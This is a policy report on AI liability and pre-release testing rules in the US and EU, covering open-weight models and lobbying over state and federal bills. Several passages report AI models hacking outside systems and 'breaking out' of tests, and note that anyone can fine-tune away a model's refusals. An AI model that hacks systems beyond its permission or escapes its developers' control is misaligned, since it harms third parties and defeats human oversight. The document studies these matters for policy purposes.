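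Under Illinois's SB 3444, frontier developers could avoid liability to victims for "critical harms" from their models. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* synopsis, a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. The bill does not distinguish between open and closed models.

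Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is much harder to prove than carelessness. Under SB 3444, the developer in the electricity case could skip the $2 million of precautions, publish its documents and owe nothing. But if its own tests had shown that retrained versions could shut down a grid, a court might call the release reckless. A developer could therefore be safer in court if it had never run the tests. Legislators could fix this by making adequate tests a condition of the safe harbour, because a published protocol may still be inadequate.

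OpenAI supported SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, which usually means a bill has missed a deadline and stalled.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar exchange at federal level in 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat. Open-weight developers might find this hard, because many keep their training data private. Careful developers may also need a safe harbour less than they think. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation and other industries to argue that thorough documentation already reduces a responsible company's exposure to liability.

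### Europe's new product rules

The EU has chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

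The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model for research should therefore be exempt. If a company builds that model into medical software and sells it, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. This is close to Slater's principle, since the seller knows its customers and has income to compensate them.

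The exclusion is less certain for a business that gives weights away. Charging for software is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Meta probably shouldn't rely on the exclusion for Muse Spark Open, because the model's licence may be too restrictive to count as free and open-source. Even a fully open licence might not qualify a business for the exclusion, whereas commercial companies can use the AI Act's open-weight exemption.

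Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the new version. If the electricity case happened in Europe, the security company would probably be liable unless it could show that the defect was in a part it had not changed. The original developer could still be liable for a defect that was there when it published the model. Courts would have to decide whether it is a defect that anyone can remove a model's refusals in minutes.

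Most of the $2 billion would fall outside the directive in any case. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so factories that lost a week's production could not claim under it. They would have to prove fault under national law.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists. The withdrawal benefited both open-weight and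 closed developers, because victims of either kind of model were left with the harder task of proving fault country by country.

### Closed developers want limits too

OpenAI supported a safe harbour that would protect Meta and Nvidia as well as itself. A closed developer that cared mainly about getting rid of open-weight rivals should prefer strict liability for modified models. In the worked example about monitoring, a closed developer gained $100 million a year when its rival stopped publishing, which could easily exceed its own expected liability. But OpenAI faces liability risk of its own, because closed developers have the most paying customers and keep records that a court can examine. Its models have also broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's opposition to the same bill is consistent with both its support for regulation and its commercial interest, since the safe harbour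 would have shielded its open-weight competitors.

Liability also divides developers from the businesses that use their models. The Future of Life Institute says in its catastrophe bill that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to these businesses, which have little ability to test the models. The bill would cancel such terms. Databricks, by contrast, told NTIA that duties should fall on companies that deploy models. The RISE Act would keep traditional malpractice standards for doctors, lawyers and engineers, who could still face claims over their use of a model even if its developer was protected.

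Businesses such as Uber and DoorDash, which signed the July letter, share Meta's interest in keeping open models legal but have the opposite interest in who pays when one causes harm. Still, they may not welcome strict liability for developers, which Kahn thinks might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for mistakes in a delivery app may prefer to run the app itself and keep the profits.

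## Testing models before release

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but victims can collect only after they have been harmed. Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still address it. For an open-weight developer, this is also the last chance to do so, so its testers have to answer harder questions than those testing a closed model.

### What a test has to show

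A closed developer sells access to a whole system, which includes the model, the filters around it and the staff who watch for misuse. Suppose the bare model can write working attack code for a software flaw in 40% of attempts. Refusal training stops 95% of such requests, and a filter catches 90% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, an attacker's success rate is

0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.002

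or 0.2%. Testers of the closed system will spend most of their effort on the two safeguards. They also need to find out whether a single trick gets past both, which would make the true rate much higher.

Once the weights are public, anyone can switch off the filter and train away the refusals, so the 40% figure is the one that applies. Even that may be too low, because a skilled group could fine-tune the model on real attack code. Testers therefore have to build the most dangerous version they can and test it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025, training versions of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. This figure is also useful to a closed developer, since someone might steal its weights, but its decision depends less on it.

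An open-weight developer can't count on catching attackers after release. If each attempt at a difficult attack has a 1% chance of working, a user whom a closed developer bans after five suspicious requests has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the ban (1 − 0.99⁵). Someone running the model at home can try 300 times, which raises the chance to about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Success rates that low are difficult to rule out. If testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that an attacker with 300 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, they would need about 17,500 failures in a row. Running that many tests is feasible in hacking, where software can check each result, but not in biology, where an expert may have to read every answer. Attackers have the same trouble in biology,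 because they can't easily find out which of 300 recipes works.

Models also become more useful after release as people find better prompts and connect them to new tools. A closed developer can test again next year and add safeguards, but an open-weight developer has to leave a margin in advance. If testers would accept a success rate of at most 30%, and expect better tools to add ten percentage points over the next two years, the model can score at most 20% on the day of release. Nobody knows the right margin, and a cautious developer could use this uncertainty to justify never publishing anything.

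When a developer has filtered dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, the useful measurement is how much it would cost to put that knowledge back. A safeguard that anyone can undo with $500 of fine-tuning protects hardly anybody, while one that takes $5 million to undo stops most criminals, though not governments.

### Who can test, and what they need

| Tester | Access needed for a closed model | What an open-weight model adds | Main weakness |
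|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has it | Time and staff to build dangerous versions before outsiders can | Loses money if it withholds the model |
| Outside auditor | The system as sold, a version without refusals, company records and staff | The weights, or a way to fine-tune them | The developer usually chooses and pays it |
| Government | The same, plus its own classified knowledge of weapons and attacks | The same, before publication | May favour or punish particular companies |

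Developers know their models best, but they also decide how to respond to safety warnings about them. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors have secure access to a company's model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance documents and staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as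 a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon and say that the top two are not yet feasible.

Some pre-release testing is easier when the developer plans to publish the weights. Closed developers hesitate to give outsiders their weights because a leak could be ruinous, but a company that will publish its weights in a month risks little by sharing them with an auditor now. After release, anyone can repeat the audit, so a careless auditor risks public embarrassment. The published weights also stay the same, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about a closed system can become misleading within days as the developer changes the model and its surrounding software. With an open-weight model, only the tools around it change, but after release the developer can no longer act on a revised finding.

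Auditor independence is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to stop shopping for favourable auditors, and people to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. These rules matter for both open-weight and closed developers, but a lenient audit of an open-weight model does more lasting damage.

### The June order

The American government already had some agreements to test AI models when the 2026 debate over testing began. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). These agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

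Officials wanted something broader because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose hacking ability the company had announced in April. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Under that draft, companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

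Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which cut the review period to 30 days. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a full 90-day review would take up half of the model's time as the company's best, and a full 30-day review would take up a sixth. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its first "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public might wait longer.

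Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order does not set a test for biological weapons or for models that escape their developers' control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later asked the government to require such tests. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. It does not exempt open weights, but officials added an exemption two months later.

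### How Fable and Mythos went offline

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a legally binding directive for Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including those living in America, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, says the department relied on export controls that exist to protect national security. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

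On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration then gave OpenAI the "green light" for a general release on 8 July. The Center accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amounted to one. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

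Their description seems fair for closed models. A company can refuse a voluntary test, but it now knows that the government can take its product off the market. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

The same threat is much weaker against open weights. American export controls generally don't apply to technology that its owner has published without limits, as Microsoft told NTIA in 2024. Even if a lawyer found a way around that, a letter to the developer couldn't disable copies on other people's computers. The government would have to intervene before publication, when it might not yet know what the model could do.

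### The August exemption

Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the framework covered only closed-source models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a national security risk. Officials also included a clause stating that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after release. They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, companies would keep the models in high-security environments, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used them.

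The limit on employees is more important than it sounds. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that many earlier proposals ignored companies' own use of unreleased models, and that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July hacks. An open-weight developer can have the same problem before publication, because an experimental model that breaks out of a test can cause harm whether or not the company planned to publish its weights.

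Supporters of the exemption can cite *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which describes open models as not yet matching the abilities of the best American closed ones. Testing takes scarce experts, so it makes sense to use them on the models most likely to be dangerous.

The framework covered only models with state-of-the-art abilities, so it already left out weaker ones. An exemption for open-weight models makes a difference only when one of them reaches that level. Their lower capability is therefore a poor reason for the exemption, though it does make the exemption unlikely to matter yet.

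The argument about China is stronger. Moonshot and Alibaba would not submit their models to the NSA, so a review would slow only American open-weight developers, which Washington wanted to catch up. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. He saw restricting those models as a separate argument about who may use and buy them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the industry than of Chinese competition. If he is right, officials might have wanted the exemption even without a Chinese rival.

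A 30-day review is a modest disadvantage, though, and an American developer could start it while preparing its release. A month's delay matters little if the next Chinese model is three months away, but it matters more if several labs are releasing models every few weeks, as they were in the second half of 2026. The administration could also have offered open-weight developers a shorter review, or reviewed only those models that outperformed every model already available for download. The second option would follow from the marginal-risk test that NTIA adopted in 2024, and it would have exempted most open releases.

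The main objection to the exemption is that it skips the models nobody can withdraw, but it also undercuts the purpose of the June order, which is to let trusted partners use a model early so that they can repair their systems before attackers get it. A closed developer can extend this head start for as long as necessary by keeping the dangerous abilities restricted, but publishing an open-weight model ends it permanently. For example, a bank that has 400 flaws to fix and can fix ten a day needs 40 days. A closed developer can give it ten more days at the end of a 30-day review, but an open-weight developer has to decide on the extra time before it publishes.

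Some open-weight developers disliked their exemption. According to Nolan, they worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and some didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. These companies might have preferred an optional review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework could also help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration presumably didn't want.

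### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House did not publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Nvidia and Meta were included, so open-weight developers had some representation, but only from two of the world's richest companies. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process.

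On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to release the White House framework for testing AI models. They accepted that officials might keep some parts secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. The signatories came from different political sides and included Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, and the Center for American Progress. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next day that the framework had still not been made public.

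Even the companies involved in the discussions had no clear definition of a new frontier model. One source told Axios (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026) that the government was in effect telling developers they would know one when they were making it. A vague rule suits companies with good contacts, because they can ask an official what it covers.

### What lobbying had to do with it

Influence is best documented for the June order. Sacks, an investor who no longer held a government job, reportedly objected to the May draft, and the final order had a shorter review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites Craig McDonogh, the founder of an advisory firm, as saying that Trump delayed signing after industry pushback, including from Sacks. The order of events is consistent with influence, but neither account shows which objection persuaded Trump or whether anyone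 had asked for a review of exactly 30 days.

The evidence on the open-weight exemption is mostly about timing. The June order did not mention open weights. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter in support of open models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the August briefing. The exemption became public on 4 August.

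Nvidia would benefit from the exemption, and Huang had access to the officials who could grant it. But Mitchell doesn't report what Huang asked for, and Huang had plenty of other business with them, including export controls on chips. The administration had also favoured open models before the letter, so officials may have drafted the exemption in June or July without any prompting. Outsiders can't check this by comparing drafts while the framework is secret. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for it, which might eventually help.

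The exemption shows that Anthropic did not get what it wanted. A week earlier, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The framework presented at the briefing, which Anthropic attended, was voluntary and covered only closed models.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after more reports of AI models hacking outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

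The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and describes in detail:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
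3. An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies to "frontier models" without defining "frontier" or distinguishing open models from closed ones. On an ordinary reading, it covers open-weight models that are capable enough. Nvidia's signature supports this reading, because its best-known models have open weights. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The leading open-weight models would qualify under that definition, since Britain's testing institute had put them four to seven months behind in the summer. But nothing in the accord would contradict a company that argued only the best few models count.

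Some of the promises work less well for open-weight models. Nvidia can monitor a model during training and on its own servers, but not on a customer's. The accord doesn't separately require developers to test modified versions, though that is the most useful thing an open-weight developer could promise. The outside auditor also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls can pass if the company intended them to do very little. An auditor might correctly confirm that Meta's filters for Muse Spark Open work perfectly on Meta's own service, but those filters wouldn't help against someone who downloaded the weights.

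The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements, penalties or inspector, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. A public promise can have some legal force, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, but a court would struggle to find that a company had broken a promise this vague. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". Sacks, according to Axios, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both men could accept these descriptions and still want very different things to happen next.

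The accord also doesn't mention the August framework, so it leaves the exemption for open weights alone. The two can coexist because the framework covers showing a model to the government, while the accord covers a company's own controls and auditors. Nothing in the published record withdraws the exemption, and it probably still stood in early December. But it was never secure. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering adding open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage, says that exempt models might face review if their abilities jumped. Outsiders can't read the framework, so they can't tell whether officials have quietly amended it.

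### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but in early December the government's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the six companies. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team |
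| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

These dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. But the list sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies are due to hire them a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts in January may have little to audit against. The list also leaves out how much access the auditors will get, whether they can publish their findings and who decides if they are independent. A company that hired a friendly firm and showed it a few documents could get the same credit on this list as one that hired a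 demanding firm and let it fine-tune every model before release.

The pledges remain voluntary and cover only six companies. Microsoft, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has its own testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord. Neither did Mistral or any of the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open-weight models. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, six large companies will have written the first draft without the smaller open-weight developers that also missed the August briefing.

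### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union legally requires providers to test models with systemic risk, whether open or closed. The tests must include attempts to make the model misbehave, and providers must keep records of the results.

The AI Act has little else on how to test models, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse have to show it some other way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

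A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess each such model for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its testers have to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, sometimes by fine-tuning the model. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote in advance, and reports to the Commission's AI Office when it releases the model. It also has to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and can't find any.

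The Code accounts for open-weight models. It requires developers to consider how they will release a model when they choose its safeguards, and the safeguards have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them, and doesn't apply to a model weaker than one that people can already download. After release, an open-weight developer that can't read its users' requests can look for misuse in public places such as code repositories and forums, though this is a poor substitute for monitoring.

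Developers still set their own limits and make their own release decisions under the Code, which is not a licence. A company with looser limits could publish a model that another would withhold. But unlike the American accord, the Code addresses the most important issue for open weights, which is what a skilled attacker could turn the model into.

Mistral signed the whole Code, which is evidence that an open-weight developer can accept testing duties. It was hardly enthusiastic, though. A week before the Code appeared, Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed the whole Code.

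Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. Meta was then the leading Western publisher of open weights, but that can't fully explain its refusal, because Mistral also publishes open weights and signed. The Code also covers copyright, which worries any company that trains on other people's work. Copyright can't fully explain the refusal either, because Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did while criticising other parts of the Code, including copyright. Meta still has to obey the Act, so if Muse Spark Open has systemic risk, Meta has to evaluate it even without signing the Code.

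The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €100 billion in sales could be fined up to €3 billion, far more than any test would cost. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In September, the American framework, unlike European law, had no public standard for reporting serious incidents, according to Axios.

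The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI could obey within hours by closing access for European customers, but Mistral could only delete the weights from its own pages and ask Hugging Face to do the same. The threat of a fine may still make Mistral test more carefully before it publishes a model, but the Commission can do little more about open-weight models.

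## How lobbying shaped frontier AI bills in the states and Congress

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's, so the strongest binding duties on American frontier developers come from the states. State and federal legislators have publicly rewritten most of their frontier AI bills several times, so outsiders can compare drafts, which they could not do with NTIA's inquiry. But sponsors also change bills for reasons other than lobbying, such as to correct mistakes or win colleagues' votes.

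### SB 1047 and the letters against it

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take steps to prevent catastrophes, such as cyberattacks that cause $500 million of damage or attacks with biological weapons. The legislature passed a heavily amended version at the end of August.

| Subject | First version, February 2024 | Final version, August 2024 | Who had pressed for change |
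|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down a model, including all copies and derivatives | Covers only the models and derivatives that the developer controls | Start-ups and open-source groups |
| Modified models | The original developer answers for derivatives, with no limit on how much others have changed them | Anyone who spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning becomes the developer of the new version | Start-ups, open-source groups and Meta |
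| Liability | The developer must give "reasonable assurance" of safety and certify compliance under penalty of perjury | The developer must take reasonable care; no perjury | Anthropic on reasonable care; start-ups on perjury |
| Enforcement | A new state agency; penalties possible before any harm | A board within an existing agency; penalties only after harm or when a threat is imminent | Anthropic |

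The shutdown clause worried open-weight developers most, because they could not comply with it. In June 2024 Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter warning that the clause would deter open releases. Wiener replied that he had never meant it to cover copies outside the developer's possession, and the final text made this explicit. The change may have been a clarification rather than a concession, but without it a court could have read the bill as a ban on publishing the largest models.

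Supporters of open models got only part of what they wanted on modified models. Meta had complained to Wiener that developers would be liable for things other people did with their models. Hugging Face, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI wrote jointly in early August about the danger to open-source development. The $10 million rule helped start-ups, since a small company could fine-tune a large open-weight model without taking on a frontier developer's duties. It helped Meta much less, because if someone spent $500 removing a model's refusals, far below the limit, Meta would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes caused by that version.

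Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. Legislators kept the compute threshold but added tests based on training cost, which protected most of the companies the firm invests in.

Of the companies' letters, Anthropic's matches the final text most closely. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators abolished the proposed agency, limited penalties before harm occurred to a few situations, and had courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The August amendments did most of this, and Wiener said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic didn't get everything, since the bill still required cloud companies to check the identities of customers who bought enough computing power to train a large model. Its chief executive,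 Dario Amodei, then stopped well short of endorsing the bill, but told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

Anthropic probably had more influence than the bill's outright opponents because amendments might win its support. If a company will oppose every version of a bill, its sponsor gains nothing by amending it for that company. In its August letter, for instance, OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead of the states. Wiener pointed out that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, so it gave him nothing to fix. Google also objected to the bill.

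Most of the changes that Anthropic won applied equally to open-weight and closed developers. A closed developer that wanted to use SB 1047 against open-weight rivals would be expected to defend the original shutdown clause and ask for strict rules on derivatives. Anthropic instead used its influence to weaken enforcement against all developers, including itself. That counts against the theory that it wanted to remove competitors, though an ordinary company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have done the same.

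Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September in a message that did not mention open weights. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

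Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz the result they wanted, but his first reason would justify a law covering more developers, which none of the four had asked for. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also publicly opposed the bill, and a governor has reasons to listen to them that don't appear in a veto message. The companies' letters are much better evidence of what they wanted than of why Newsom vetoed the bill.

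### What SB 53 kept

Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, largely around the transparency recommendations in the expert report that Newsom had requested. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| Duty | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Yes | Dropped |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes, where the developer controls it | Dropped |
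| Hire an outside auditor | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Kept for large developers |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

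At the 2024 prices used earlier, a model just above the compute threshold would cost about $165 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been about $16.5 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it would have been $100 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million regardless of the model's cost.

SB 53 dropped nearly every provision that would have treated open-weight developers differently from closed ones. Open-weight developers may learn about fewer incidents than closed developers do, but the law doesn't require them to stop publishing weights for that reason.

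Companies' positions changed accordingly. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal law. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards a national standard. OpenAI had earlier asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed Europe's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law includes a narrower provision that lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

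Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, saying that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions but still regulated how companies develop AI, which it thought would favour the largest developers. Its objection is more about company size than open weights, since Meta publishes weights and could accept the law. Most of the firm's start-ups would be exempt from SB 53, so it may have been less worried about that law than about what the other forty-nine states might pass.

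### New York and Massachusetts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The revised version dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers.

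The ban on release was the most important clause for open weights, because such a ban is most useful when a release is permanent. It would also have burdened closed developers, and the industry generally opposed it, so its removal doesn't show that the open-weight side had special influence. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by October 2026 New York, California and Illinois all had frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

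In Massachusetts, two closed developers disagreed about how far a state should go in regulating frontier AI. Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings. That version also allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that did not comply and seek civil penalties. Some weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these provisions, according to an Axios article on the two companies' warnings about open models.

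Neither closed developer would have gained customers from the stronger version, because Meta or Mistral could pay for independent tests and keep publishing weights. On financial grounds alone, both closed developers would therefore have preferred the weaker text, as in the testing-only row of the worked example. Anthropic may have believed in the tests, or expected to do well in them and wanted the results published. But the repeated tests would do less good after an open-weight release, because the developer could do little about a failure except warn people.

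### How preemption works

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also displace state laws on a whole subject. A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states can add to, while a federal *ceiling* stops them from adding anything. If Congress required developers to publish safety plans, a state could also require outside audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

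Supporters of a ceiling worry that each state will write a different law. Ball's draft statute includes a finding that such a patchwork impedes competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". One good argument for this is specific to open weights. A closed developer that dislikes one state's law can block customers there. If an open-weight developer blocks downloads from that state, people elsewhere can still pass on copies, so the developer may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or risk a court case.

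The case against a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that states have passed frontier laws and Congress hasn't. If Congress replaces state laws with a weak federal one and then doesn't strengthen it for ten years, states can't fill the gap. Open-weight and closed developers could both benefit from that, which helps explain the alliance behind Leading the Future.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year pause on state AI laws, with almost no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the pause by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws that November. Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for preemption, which gave safety groups something to bargain over.

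### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill on 4 June 2026. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models.

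Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office on the state laws the bill would displace. The document lists a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It also says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own.

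Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a co-founder of the election group that Anthropic funds, said the draft turned the current minimum requirements into a federal maximum. ARI had already begun running ads in Trahan's state asking her to oppose a ban on state laws.

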